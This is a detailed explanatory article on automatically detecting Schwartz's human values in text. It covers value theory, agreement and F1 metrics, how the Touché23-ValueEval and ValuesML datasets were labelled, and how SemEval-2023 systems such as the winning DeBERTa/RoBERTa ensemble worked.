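# Automated detection of human values in text

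## What does it mean to find a value in a text?

Automated detection of human values uses software to label a text with the values it draws on, such as security, tolerance or achievement. The text may be an argument from a debate, a party manifesto, a social media post or an interview answer. Political scientists and psychologists use these labels to compare the values that parties, newspapers or countries appeal to, in collections too large for anyone to read. Computer scientists also hope to use them for tasks such as selecting arguments to suit an audience and ranking posts in a feed.

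Most research on detecting values in text takes its account of what a value is from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His theory grew out of questionnaires in which people rate what matters to them. Applying it to sentences people wrote for other purposes raises difficulties that questionnaires do not.

### Schwartz's definition

Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, listed five features of values on which he found wide agreement among researchers. A value (1) is a belief, (2) concerns a desirable end state, such as a safe country, or a desirable way of behaving, such as honesty, (3) holds across situations, (4) guides how people choose or judge actions, people and events, and (5) ranks in importance relative to the person's other values. Schwartz used these features to distinguish values such as security and independence from thirst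 or a preference for blue ties. Schwartz (2022) later added that values are linked to feeling, and distinguished them from norms and attitudes, which usually concern one action, object or situation.

*SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2023), the organisers' report on a competition in detecting the values behind arguments, illustrates the definition with a short example. The example argument is that social media is good for us because, although people may become less polite, it "fosters free speech". To understand this, a reader has to recognise the belief that people being free to speak is a desirable end state in general, not only on social media. To agree with it, the reader must also rank that freedom above politeness, or, in Schwartz's terms, self-direction above conformity, since the conclusion is that social media is good even if people become less polite.

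The example is easy because "free speech" comes close to naming the value. *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, an earlier paper by the same group (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022), has a harder one: "anyone who commits a crime should be prosecuted". No value appears in the wording. The sentence persuades only someone who connects it with a value such as proper behaviour or a safe country, which is why the paper describes values as "behind" arguments. Finding a value therefore means supplying a missing reason.

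### The circle of values

The definition does not specify which values there are. Schwartz derived ten values from three requirements that every society has to meet: satisfying individuals' biological needs, coordinating how people interact, and ensuring that groups survive. Conformity, for instance, comes from the need for people to restrain impulses that might hurt others.

He then arranged the ten values in a circle based on how compatible they are to pursue together. Seeking personal success tends to get in the way of helping others, so achievement and benevolence lie on opposing sides. Accepting inherited customs discourages the search for novelty, so tradition conflicts with stimulation. Neighbours on the circle share a motive. Power and achievement both involve social superiority and esteem, and universalism and benevolence both involve concern for others. The circle divides into four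 higher-order groups that form two opposing pairs: openness to change and conservation, and self-enhancement and self-transcendence.

Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, cut the same circle into 19 narrower values.

| Value in the 10-value version | What it aims at | Values in the 19-value version | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting for oneself | Thought; action | Openness to change |
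| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty | Stimulation | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Hedonism | Shared by openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, control of people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (public image) | Self-enhancement, with face on the border with conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal | Conservation |
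| Conformity | Restraint, keeping to expectations | Rules; interpersonal | Conservation |
| Tradition | Keeping cultural and religious customs | Tradition; humility | Conservation, with humility on the border with self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance | Self-transcendence |

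Dividing a broad value into narrower ones can change a conclusion. Schwartz and colleagues cite research in Italy, Spain and Germany on why people expect harm from immigration. Societal security, the wish for a stable and orderly society, strongly predicted that expectation in all three countries, while personal security did not predict it at all, a difference that a single "security" score would have hidden.

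How many values to divide the continuum into is still a choice. Schwartz conceded in 1992 that his partition was "arbitrary", since the underlying motives blend into one another. In 2022, Kiesel and colleagues compared his list with three other value surveys and a sample of their arguments, added nine specific values, and created one new category, "universalism: objectivity", for being logical and having an objective view. Their competition accordingly used 20 categories. Because values form a continuum, annotators who disagree over whether a sentence expresses benevolence or universalism may both understand the sentence and differ only over where the theory draws the line.

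The evidence for the circle is broad, but it comes from questionnaires. Schwartz's 1994 article drew on 25,863 respondents in 44 countries, mostly teachers and students, who rated 56 values as guiding principles in their lives. So far, values in text have fit the same pattern only roughly. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022) counted value words in people's stories. The values did not relate to each other as the theory predicts, although a broad split between personal and social concerns was visible.

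### Expressed, held and perceived values

Four things are easy to confuse: what a text is about, the value it expresses, the value its writer holds, and the value a reader sees in it.

Topic is the easiest thing to separate from value. In their 2022 paper, Kiesel and colleagues used the same social media argument with a different benefit, that it "makes our lives much easier". The topic, the conclusion and the concession about politeness stay the same, but the value is now a comfortable life. Arguments on different topics can also express the same values. Among the sample arguments from the 2023 competition, one defends economic sanctions and another opposes the torture of rapists, and both have the same two labels, societal security and universalism: concern. Tone doesn't identify the value either, since a sentence deploring censorship expresses freedom as much as one praising a free press.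 The news and manifesto corpus that Yeste and Rosso (2026) use in *Human Values in a Single Sentence* separately records whether a sentence portrays the value as attained or constrained.

A writer may also express a value without holding it. Speechwriters do this as part of their job, and people arguing before a sceptical audience may appeal to that audience's values. Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues (2020), in *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, compared counts of value words in people's writing with the same people's questionnaire answers. They found consistent correlations for seven of the ten values, but only of about 0.1 to 0.4, where 1 would be a perfect match. Fischer and colleagues, using the same dictionary, found average correlations of 0.07 and 0.12 for autobiographical stories and 0.01 for stories that people made up in response to ambiguous material.

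These low figures have two possible explanations, which the studies cannot fully separate. Word counts may be a poor measure of what the text expresses, or people may really express values other than the ones they rank highest. One detail in Fischer and colleagues supports the second explanation for at least part of the gap. Achievement was more prominent in the stories than in the questionnaires, but the instructions had asked participants to describe a great challenge and how they dealt with it, which invites nearly everybody to write about success.

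Readers differ in the values they perceive in a text. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, define value expression as the extent to which a post expresses attributes associated with a value. One post in their collection made the point that not every disability is visible. All the annotators, the people who read and labelled the posts, agreed that it strongly expressed universal concern and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some took the post as a reminder to be humble about judging others, while others saw little humility in it.

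Nobody can observe the expressed value directly, so researchers approximate it from perceived values. They ask several annotators, take the majority or the average, and use the result as the reference label for scoring a system. This is reasonable where readers mostly agree, but for the humility label on the disability post, a majority vote would reduce a real division among readers to a yes or no. Epstein and colleagues hold that both readings of the post are valid and that not every case has a single correct answer, whereas the yes-or-no format of the 2023 competition assumes that every case does.

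### From hand coding to language models

Asking people about their values also has problems. Ponizovskiy and colleagues list biased answers, the influence of the experimenter, tired participants and high costs, which often keep samples too small. Cheng and Fleischmann (2010), in *Developing a meta‐inventory of human values*, add that people may express in writing what they would not want to state in a survey. Surveys also cannot be given to people from the past, such as newspaper readers in 1910.

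Some of these advantages assume that text reveals what its writer values, which the weak correlations make doubtful. The case for using text is much stronger when the text itself is the object of study, as when a historian asks which values editorials appealed to during a war. The historian is looking for the values the editorials express, whatever the editors privately believed.

The oldest way to find a value in a text is to have people read the text and mark passages. In 1942 the political scientist Harold Lasswell, quoted in *Content Analysis Introduction*, complained of analysts who characterised texts without stating their criteria or checking their judgements against those of other trained people. Researchers now address both complaints with codebooks, which set out the criteria, and agreement statistics, which measure how far coders agree. Ponizovskiy and colleagues describe a study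 in which Portman hand-coded the values in Finnish parliamentary speeches from 1809 to 2000. She added spiritual and work-related values to Schwartz's ten because Finnish political debate seemed to require them. Human readers can recognise a value that no word in the text names, but hand-coding is slow, and Fischer and colleagues also call it relatively subjective.

Word lists made the counting automatic. In *A new archival approach to the study of values and value-behavior relations*, Bardi, Calogero and Mullen (2008) built a lexicon based on Schwartz's theory, with only three words for each of the ten values. They applied it to American newspapers from across the twentieth century and found that the words' frequencies rose and fell with major historical and political events. The later dictionary by Ponizovskiy and colleagues has more than 1,000 terms. A longer list finds more, but any list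 misses the sentence about prosecuting criminals and counts "freedom" even when it is only part of a street name.

Trained classifiers learn from examples instead. Researchers collect passages that annotators have labelled and use them to train a text encoder, a neural network such as DeBERTa that represents each word in context. The trained model then marks each value as present or absent in a new passage. Kiesel and colleagues believed their 2022 paper was the first to do this for the values behind arguments. The method needs thousands of labelled passages, and the model also learns the annotators' habits.

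Prompted language models don't need labelled examples, at least in principle. In zero-shot labelling, a researcher describes the values in ordinary language and asks the model for labels or scores. For a rough first sorting of 87,446 posts, Epstein and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a short description of each of the 19 values and had it rate every post from 0 to 6 on each one. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) calls this kind of labelling a lightweight alternative. Researchers can change the list of values with a few minutes of editing instead of a new round of annotation.

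All these methods start with someone deciding which values to look for and how to describe them. *Designer projection* means attributing to people values that come from whoever chose the taxonomy, texts, instructions or model. It differs from *annotator projection*, an annotator's tendency to see their own values in a text.

### How to score agreement on a rare value

Researchers judge a labeller, human or machine, by comparing its labels with someone else's. For values, the most obvious measure, the share of cases on which the two agree, is badly misleading. Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, read the same 100 sentences. Each marks humility in five of them, but only two of those sentences are the same.

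| | Ben marks humility | Ben does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana marks humility | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ana does not | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Their raw agreement is high, at 94%, because they agree on the two sentences that both marked and the 92 that neither did. The 92 easy negatives hide the fact that Ana and Ben disagree about most of the sentences in which either of them found humility. A third annotator who never marked humility would agree with Ana on 95 sentences, one more than Ben does.

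Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that the label frequencies alone would produce. If Ana and Ben each scattered five marks at random, both would mark a given sentence with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and neither would mark it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Expected agreement is the sum, 90.5%. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond this level, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond it:

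κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotator who never marks humility scores 0. For a common value, the same raw agreement can give a high kappa. If Ana and Ben each marked security in 50 of the 100 sentences, with 47 in common, they would again agree on 94, but expected agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.88.

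Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It also works with more than two annotators, missing labels and graded scales. For Ana and Ben's humility labels, alpha is also about 0.37.

Raw agreement means little without context. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two people independently chose the most prominent of Schwartz's ten values in each of 1,000 Russian texts. They agreed on 62.4% of the texts, with a kappa of .582. These figures imply that chance would produce about 10% agreement, roughly what ten equally common labels would give. After correcting for chance, this 62% is better agreement than the 94% on humility, although choosing one label out of ten is a different task from marking a single value present or absent.

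Precision and recall treat one set of labels as the reference and ignore the easy negatives. If Ana's marks are the reference and Ben's are a system's output, precision is the share of the system's marks that are right, 2 of 5, or 0.40. Recall is the share of the reference marks that the system found, also 2 of 5. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is also 0.40. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a system that marked humility everywhere would get a low F1, because its recall would be perfect but its precision only 0.05.

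Each of the 19 or 20 values has its own F1 score, and macro-F1 averages them with equal weight. In the example above, security has an F1 of 0.94 and humility 0.40, so the macro-F1 over the two is 0.67. Micro-F1, which pools all the marks before calculating a score, would be 0.89, because most of the marks are for security and humility has little effect. Kiesel and colleagues chose macro-F1 for their competition so that each category would count the same however rare it was.

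Macro-F1 is usually the plain average of the F1 scores for each value, but the competition averaged precision and recall over the values first and then took the harmonic mean of those two averages. The two methods agree for Ana and Ben, but they can give very different results. If a system has precision 1 and recall 0.2 on one value, and precision 0.2 and recall 1 on another, the average of its F1 scores is 0.33, while the competition's formula gives 0.60.

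Researchers normally calculate these scores for each value separately, so the scores don't reflect how close two values are on the circle. If a system labels a text universalism when the reference label is benevolence, that counts as one miss and one false alarm, the same as if it had chosen power.

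## How are the human labels made?

The 2023 and 2024 competitions each used a large collection of labelled text. Crowdworkers labelled arguments for the 2023 competition, and researchers who study values labelled sentences from news articles and party manifestos for the 2024 one. Both collections use versions of Schwartz's list, but the same label doesn't mean quite the same thing in both, because the two groups answered different questions about different kinds of text.

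### Turning texts into arguments

In 2022, Kiesel and colleagues compiled 5,270 arguments into a dataset named Webis-ArgValues-22. Each argument has a conclusion, a premise, and a stance, which records whether the premise is for or against the conclusion. Of these arguments, 5,020 came from an existing dataset, IBM-ArgQ-Rank-30kArgs, for which crowdworkers had written arguments for and against 71 controversial topics. Kiesel and colleagues kept arguments that at least half of the raters had judged good enough to use in a speech, and reworded the topics as conclusions. Existing argument datasets are almost all Western, so the researchers collected the other 250 arguments from African, Chinese and Indian websites.

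Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues extended the collection to 9,324 arguments for the 2023 competition (*The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, 2024). The extended collection's six sources do not include the African editorials.

| Source | Arguments | How the researchers prepared the text |
|---|---|---|
| IBM-ArgQ-Rank-30kArgs | 7,368 | Used the crowdworkers' arguments as premises and the topics as conclusions |
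| Conference on the Future of Europe, an EU platform for citizens' proposals | 1,098 | Took conclusions from proposals and premises from the comments on them, in English only |
| Group Discussion Ideas, an Indian debating website | 399 | Reworded and shortened the listed pros and cons where necessary |
| Nahj al-Balagha, a collection of Islamic sermons, letters and sayings | 279 | Extracted or distilled premises, wrote conclusions, translated from Farsi |
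| Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site | 100 | Picked out and rephrased key points, translated from Chinese |
| *The New York Times* | 80 | Chose especially clear arguments from 12 editorials on the pandemic |

The first three sources make up the main dataset, which the organisers divided into parts for training, validation and testing. The other three are for checking whether a system still works on unfamiliar kinds of text.

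Some of these arguments differ greatly from what their original author wrote. For the Nahj al-Balagha, the researchers first collected 302 premises, copying 181 word for word and distilling 121 from longer passages. They wrote the conclusions themselves and reworded a few statements to oppose the conclusion. They worked from Farsi translations of the Arabic, then machine-translated the results into English and had native Farsi speakers check the output. An annotator who finds humility in such an argument is responding partly to the researchers' and translators' wording, so designer projection can start before anyone assigns a value.

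### Fifty-four questions per argument

The crowdworkers judged each argument on 54 values that were narrower than the 20 categories. Most of these values were taken from survey items, and they had names such as "be creative", "have good health" and "be honoring elders". For each argument, the workers had to imagine someone using the premise to argue for or against the conclusion. They then answered a yes-or-no question about every value: if asked "Why is that good?", might this person answer that it is good to be creative, for example? Three workers answered all 54 questions for each argument.

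The word "might" allows any value that could plausibly justify the premise, including values the speaker never hinted at. But workers were also told that one to five values were typical and that they should avoid marking more than ten.

Workers took 2 minutes and 40 seconds per argument on average, or about three seconds per question. Kiesel and colleagues made this pace possible by providing keyboard shortcuts and showing each worker the values in the same order every time. All the workers were in the United States. In a trial round, the researchers rejected 154 pieces of work (5%) for ignoring the instructions. They then chose 27 people to label most of the collection. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues managed to rehire 13 of them for the extension.

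### From three answers to one label

Both teams combined the three answers with MACE, a statistical model that uses the pattern of agreement among annotators to estimate how reliable each one is, and gives reliable annotators more weight. The 2022 team ran it separately for each value, so a worker's answers could have more weight for health than for humility. The result usually resembles a majority vote but can differ from it.

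The researchers also corrected some labels by hand. In 2022 they kept only the five to seven most prevalent values for 48 arguments to which MACE had given more than ten. For the extension, one author, an expert on values, reviewed 727 arguments on which the crowdworkers disagreed. These came from the Nahj al-Balagha and *The New York Times*, or were arguments for which MACE had low confidence.

The researchers then grouped the 54 values into 20 categories. An argument belongs to a category if it has at least one of the category's values, so "be forgiving" alone is enough for benevolence: caring. This rule favours categories with more values. Benevolence: caring contains five values and hedonism only one. If annotators wrongly gave a "yes" on 3% of arguments for each value, independently of one another, hedonism would have a false label on 3% of arguments and benevolence: caring on about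 14%. Some categories may therefore be more common partly because the researchers divided them into more values.

The competition's web page, Touché's *Human Value Detection 2023* (2023), gives a few labelled examples. One argument opposes a ban on school prayer because students who want to pray should be allowed to if it does not interfere with classes. Its labels are self-direction: thought, self-direction: action, tradition, and universalism: concern, all of which are easy to defend. Another argument supports abolishing "three-strikes" laws because they can imprison young people for life without a chance to straighten out their lives. Its labels are achievement, face, benevolence: caring, universalism: tolerance, and universalism: objectivity. They do not include universalism: concern, which covers justice and is probably the label many readers would name first.

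Agreement among the workers was moderate. Kiesel and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, averaged over the 54 values, and Mirzakhmedova and colleagues report 0.41 for the new arguments. Neither paper gives alpha for each value, so readers can't tell whether workers disagreed about all the values to a similar degree or much more about some than others. Kiesel and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the difficulty of judging 54 values at once, which led workers to confuse some of them despite the descriptions.

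### Why the organisers added objectivity

People in debates often argue that a decision should follow the evidence, but Schwartz's list of values has no obvious place for this. Kiesel and colleagues added nine values to the list from the Rokeach Value Survey, the Life Values Inventory and the World Values Survey. Seven of them fitted into Schwartz's existing categories. For example, privacy went under "self-direction: action" and being loving went under "benevolence: caring".

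The other two, "be logical" and "have an objective view", needed a new category because they are not directly related to the universal needs behind Schwartz's categories. The researchers placed the new category, universalism: objectivity, on the circle between universalism: tolerance, which involves openness to other people's thinking, and self-direction: thought, which involves thinking for oneself.

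The category proved useful for arguments. In the 2023 collection, 13% of arguments have the label "have an objective view" and nearly 12% have "be logical", compared with 5% for protecting the environment. Among the comments on the future of Europe, 21% have the label "be logical".

Objectivity's position on the circle has weaker support than the others because the researchers chose it based on the value's meaning, without questionnaire data of the kind Schwartz used. Annotators can also easily apply the label to an argument just because it is logical, although the description covers only arguments "towards" a rational way of thinking, which treat logic as something worth striving for. The objectivity label on the three-strikes argument may be such a mistake, since the premise contains no appeal to objectivity.

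Annotators could also suggest missing values, and they submitted 48 descriptions, such as "be humane", "be fair" and "be modern". The researchers decided that existing values or combinations of them covered most of these. The 2024 data went back to Schwartz's 19 values, which do not include objectivity.

### Experts reading the news

The dataset used in the 2024 competition came from a project that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated from May 2023 to April 2024. *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset, which contains 2,648 texts with 74,231 sentences in Bulgarian, Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Turkish. Of these texts, 2,354 are news articles and 294 are excerpts from the manifestos of 70 parties.

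The articles are not a random sample of the press. For the seven EU languages, the team drew 32,500 articles per language at random and selected about 600 of them by topic. The leader of each language group then picked up to 300 that looked "value-laden", judging at first from short excerpts. Earlier work had found identifiable values in only about a third of texts, and the researchers did not want experts spending time on market reports and sports results. They state that the dataset does not represent news in general. Because the articles were preselected for values, the frequency of a value in these data can't be taken as its frequency in the press.

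All 66 annotators had research experience with values. They studied a guide to the 19 values and then practised on flashcards that each showed a sentence and a set of possible values. The cards came in four levels of difficulty, and the team used the hardest ones to develop shared rules for unclear cases. Finally, everyone labelled European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's 2022 State of the Union address and discussed the results within their language group. Group leaders continued to meet weekly to discuss difficult cases, and the team added the solutions to the guide.

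The annotators highlighted passages, usually no longer than a sentence, and labeled each with one value, or with several if the text clearly expressed them. In ambiguous cases, they were encouraged in training to choose the dominant value, the one expressed most directly and explicitly.

Annotators also marked each value as attained, constrained or undecided. For example, presenting a policy as ensuring freedom and democracy expresses attained universalism, while calling it a threat to our safety expresses constrained security. Annotators marked most values as attained more often than constrained, but they had instructions to prefer "attained" in ambiguous cases, which must account for some of the difference. Security was the exception, perhaps because political texts are so often about threats to it.

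For the published data, the researchers split the texts into sentences. If a highlighted passage covered several sentences, they gave each one the passage's label. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024) describes the competition's two tasks: finding the values in each sentence and deciding whether the sentence attains or constrains them.

Two experts labelled 82% of the texts, and a single expert labelled 12%. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.486 for the 19 values and 0.546 when the researchers merged them into Schwartz's ten. Both figures are below 0.667, a commonly cited threshold. Merging neighbouring values raised agreement only slightly, so most of the disagreement was probably not about fine distinctions such as personal versus societal security. Agreement on the 19 values varied widely by language, from 0.340 for German to 0.680 for Greek. Each language had its own texts and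 its own team, so differences in either could explain the variation.

The experts' alpha of 0.486 and the crowdworkers' 0.49 measure different kinds of agreement, so their similarity does not show that expertise made no difference. Scharfbillig and colleagues calculated alpha only for pairs of passages that overlapped by at least half of their words, so a sentence that one expert highlighted and the other left blank did not count. Their alpha therefore measures whether experts choose the same value after both have found one, while the crowdworkers' alpha includes disagreement about whether a value is there at all. For a fairer comparison, the researchers cite earlier work in which experts' alpha was about 0.10 higher than that of non-experts.

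### Everyday situations in ValueNet

ValueNet (Qiu et al., 2022) contains about 21,000 one-sentence descriptions of social situations, many about ordinary matters such as whether to say "I miss mom". Annotators judged them against Schwartz's original ten values, and each label is a "utility" between −1 and +1.

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues compare the situation in ValueNet to a conclusion and the utility to a stance. There is no premise to explain why the action serves or harms the value. In their own data, annotators judge the premise. A system trained on ValueNet therefore learns which actions go with which values. This differs from recognising the values someone appeals to when giving a reason.

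### Why some texts have many labels and others none

The arguments have far more labels each than the news sentences. In each part of the main 2023 dataset, Kiesel and colleagues found that 88% to 92% of arguments had two or more value categories. Only one of the 8,865 main arguments has no value label. For the 2024 data, Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, found that about 49% of sentences had no value label and about 6% had more than one.

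| | Touché23-ValueEval | ValuesML |
|---|---|---|
| What receives a label | An argument | A sentence |
| Number | 9,324 | 74,231 |
| Values | 54, grouped into 20 categories | 19 |
| Annotators | Three crowdworkers per argument | Usually two experts per text |
| Task | Answer yes or no for every value | Highlight passages and prefer the dominant value |
| Combining the labels | MACE, with some expert review | Expert curators |
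| Without a value | One argument in the main dataset | About half of sentences |
| With two or more | 88–92% of arguments in the main dataset | About 6% of sentences |

The unit of text partly explains why arguments nearly always receive a value label while many news sentences receive none. An argument says why something is good or bad, but many sentences in a news article only report what happened. Labeling by sentence also divides an article's values among many units. The average text in ValuesML has 28 sentences, with an average of 0.58 labels each, or about 16 labels per text. Many of these labels repeat the same value, but few articles would have no label if the unit were the whole article.

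In the 2023 data, crowdworkers answered the same 54 questions about every source, so comparing the sources partly tests how much the text affects the labels. Two or more categories were assigned to 81% of arguments from Zhihu, 41% from *The New York Times* and 33% from the Nahj al-Balagha. One of the newspaper arguments labeled with no values has a premise about how cold the Pfizer vaccine must stay before use. The text evidently makes a large difference, although the expert's review of the newspaper and religious arguments may also have removed some labels.

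The instructions probably widened the gap. Crowdworkers had to accept or reject each of 54 values, and a value only had to be a possible justification to qualify. Experts started with unmarked text and looked for the most explicit value. An expert following the ValuesML rules might well label the school prayer argument only with self-direction: action, whereas the 2023 data give it four labels. The selection of value-laden articles for ValuesML narrowed the gap, so a random sample of news would probably have even fewer labels. To separate the effect of the text from that of the instructions, annotators would have to label the same texts under both sets of instructions.

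These figures therefore don't show that debaters appeal to more values than journalists. Because of the same difference, a classifier trained on the argument data will tend to assign several values to everything it labels, and in a news article it may assign values to plain statements of fact.

### What merging removes

Scharfbillig and colleagues give an example of disagreement that a single label hides. In a text about American school buses, one expert highlighted a clause about getting more qualified drivers to take children to school safely, and labelled it universalism: concern. Another highlighted a longer passage that included the clause, and labelled it societal security. Both readings are reasonable, since the clause is about both protecting children and public safety. In ValuesML, a curator, usually someone with long experience of values research, settled such disagreements by consulting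 the guidelines and earlier decisions. The curator could choose one of the labels, change where the passage started or ended, or discard the annotation.

Merging the votes can even remove a value that all the annotators recognised. Suppose three crowdworkers all think an argument appeals to caring for others, but one says yes only to "be helpful", another only to "be loving" and the third only to "be forgiving". Each value has one vote out of three, so a majority vote rejects all of them, and the argument is not labelled with benevolence: caring. Grouping the values first would have made the decision unanimous. MACE weights the votes differently but has the same weakness when it handles each value separately. It is hard to say how often this happened. However, one of the arguments left without any value comes from the Nahj al-Balagha and urges people to be kind to everyone, and it is unlikely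 that the workers carefully considered it and found no value in it.

MACE also assumes that each question has one true answer, and it rates annotators who often disagree with the others as less reliable. This makes sense for annotators who click at random, but less so for those who consistently read arguments from a different point of view, because the model can't easily tell the two groups apart.

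Merging labels cannot recover interpretations that no annotator gave. The crowdworkers, who were based in the United States, labelled Chinese posts and medieval Islamic teaching, and Kiesel and colleagues warn that annotators from one culture may misinterpret the values implied in another's texts. ValuesML had a separate team for each language, which brought annotators closer to the culture of the texts but made it harder to keep the labels consistent. German annotators chose universalism: tolerance for a wish to bring the Russian and Ukrainian leaders together, and Greek annotators chose interpersonal conformity for an American official's call on Turkey to reduce tensions. The group leaders reviewed such cases together to check whether the labels made sense in each language.

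Some of the disagreement is error, which merging is meant to remove. People who spend three seconds on a question will make mistakes, and a label that averages their answers is better than any one worker's answer. But Scharfbillig and colleagues argue that disagreement also reflects real ambiguity in the texts, and a single yes or no does not distinguish ambiguity from error. This affects how researchers later score systems. If the curator chose "societal security" for the school bus clause, a system that answers "universalism: concern" is marked wrong, although a trained expert gave the same answer.

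## What did the 2023 SemEval competition show?

SemEval is a yearly workshop where research teams build systems for the same task and the organisers score them on the same hidden test data. In January 2023, 39 teams submitted systems that predicted the value labels of the Touché23-ValueEval arguments. Almost all of them fine-tuned text encoders on the labelled examples. The results therefore reflect trained classifiers from before researchers commonly prompted large language models for this kind of work.

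### The task and its score

A system receives an argument and one value category, and decides whether the argument draws on that category. It does this for all 20 categories, so an argument can have any number of labels. The main test set has 1,576 arguments, so it requires 31,520 yes-or-no decisions.

In a talk about the competition, Kiesel and colleagues distinguished the question annotators asked, why something is good, from the question of why it is true. For example, evidence could support the premise that a universal basic income would make many people's lives more secure, while the value of personal security explains why that would be good.

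Teams could train on 5,393 labelled arguments and tune their systems on another 1,896. Kiesel and colleagues put all arguments with the same conclusion into the same part of the data, so a system could not score well just by learning which values usually come up in debates about a particular topic, such as whaling.

The organisers ranked systems by the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, not by the usual macro-F1. Fang, Fang and Nguyen (2023), in *Epicurus at SemEval-2023 Task 4*, calculated both. On the main test the difference was small: the best system scored 0.56 by the official formula and 0.551 by the usual one, and the organisers' BERT baseline scored 0.42 and 0.391. The difference mattered more on the religious arguments, where three of Fang and colleagues' four models beat BERT by the usual formula but none did by the official one.

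The simplest baseline assigns all 20 value categories to every argument and gets an F1 score of 0.26. Its recall is perfect, so its average precision must be about 0.15. This means that an average category applies to about 15% of the test arguments, and that each argument has about three labels on average.

### One argument through the winning system

The teams took code names from Wikipedia's list of ethicists, and the winner was Adam Smith. In *Adam-Smith at SemEval-2023 Task 4*, Schroter, Dementieva and Groh (2023) illustrate how their system works with the argument that whaling shouldn't be banned because it is part of many cultures. The reference labels for this argument are "tradition" and "conformity: interpersonal"; the latter covers not upsetting or harming others.

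The system first joins the premise, stance and conclusion into one string, such as "whaling is part of a great number of cultures against We should ban whaling". The string is clumsy English, but it resembles ordinary text more than three separate fields do.

Twelve models then process the string independently. In each, an encoder turns the text into a list of numbers, and an added layer converts those numbers into 20 confidences between 0 and 1, one per category. Six of the encoders are DeBERTa models and six are RoBERTa models, both improved versions of BERT. For each type, the team stopped training three models when their error on held-out arguments was lowest and three when their F1 was highest. The team held out a different set of 500 arguments for each model in a group of three.

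Next, the system averages the twelve confidences for each category and assigns every category whose average is above a single threshold, 0.26. Suppose the averages are 0.85 for tradition, 0.31 for interpersonal conformity, 0.22 for universalism: tolerance, and less for everything else. The system would assign tradition and interpersonal conformity, and both would be right. With a threshold of 0.5, it would miss interpersonal conformity.

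Schroter and colleagues chose the threshold by testing every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on 300 arguments that none of the models had seen. The result, 0.26, means accepting some labels that are more likely wrong than right by the system's own estimate, but this can raise F1. For a single category, F1 equals twice the number of correct labels divided by the sum of assigned and reference labels. Adding a label with probability p of being correct adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises the score whenever p is greater than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.56, the break-even point is 0.28. The competition's formula is slightly different and the models' confidences are not exact probabilities, but the threshold the team found is close to this figure.

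The threshold of 0.26 suits the competition's score, but a researcher who reuses the system to find passages to quote as examples of a value, and doesn't mind missing some, would do better with a higher threshold.

After the competition, Schroter and colleagues tested parts of their twelve-model ensemble separately on the main test, and the smaller versions did about as well. The full ensemble had scored 0.561, while three DeBERTa models scored 0.566 and a single one scored 0.554. The team had chosen the full ensemble because it was slightly ahead on their internal test of 500 arguments.

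### Larger models, definitions and questions

The second-placed team, John Arthur, used one large model. Balikas (2023), in *John-Arthur at SemEval-2023 Task 4*, fine-tuned the largest DeBERTa available to him, with a threshold of 0.20, and scored 0.553. The choice of encoder made a big difference on the validation data, where the smallest DeBERTa scored 0.36, a large RoBERTa 0.50 and the largest DeBERTa 0.53. Other refinements, such as different ways of summarising the encoder's output, helped some small models but not the largest one.

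More labelled data also helped. Balikas submitted the same model twice, and its score rose from 0.53 to 0.55 when he added the validation arguments to the training set. The score for interpersonal conformity rose the most, from 0.50 to 0.69. The organisers' overview attributes the overall rise to 100 extra arguments from Zhihu, but according to Balikas, the lower-scoring run already included those, and the higher-scoring run added about 1,900 arguments from the main dataset.

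Neither of the top two systems received any explanation of what the values mean. To them, "humility" was just column 14, and they had to work out its meaning from the examples. Several teams tried to supply it. Fang and colleagues treated value detection as a measurement problem, as a survey researcher would. A questionnaire measures achievement with several items because achievement has several aspects, such as being ambitious and being capable, and then averages the answers. Their system does much the same:

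1. It takes only the premise, because the team judged that the conclusion and stance added nothing about the values.
2. It pairs the premise with several statements for each category, all in the form "It is important to ...". The team took these from the annotators' instructions or from value surveys.
3. For each pair, a BERT model decides whether the premise implies the statement. This is known as natural language inference.
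4. The system averages the decisions for each category and applies a threshold.

The best official score for this approach was 0.46, compared with 0.42 for the BERT baseline. Statements from the annotators' instructions worked better than survey items on the main test, probably because the people who labeled the data had read those instructions. Survey items worked better on the religious arguments. Two or three statements per category worked about as well as the full set.

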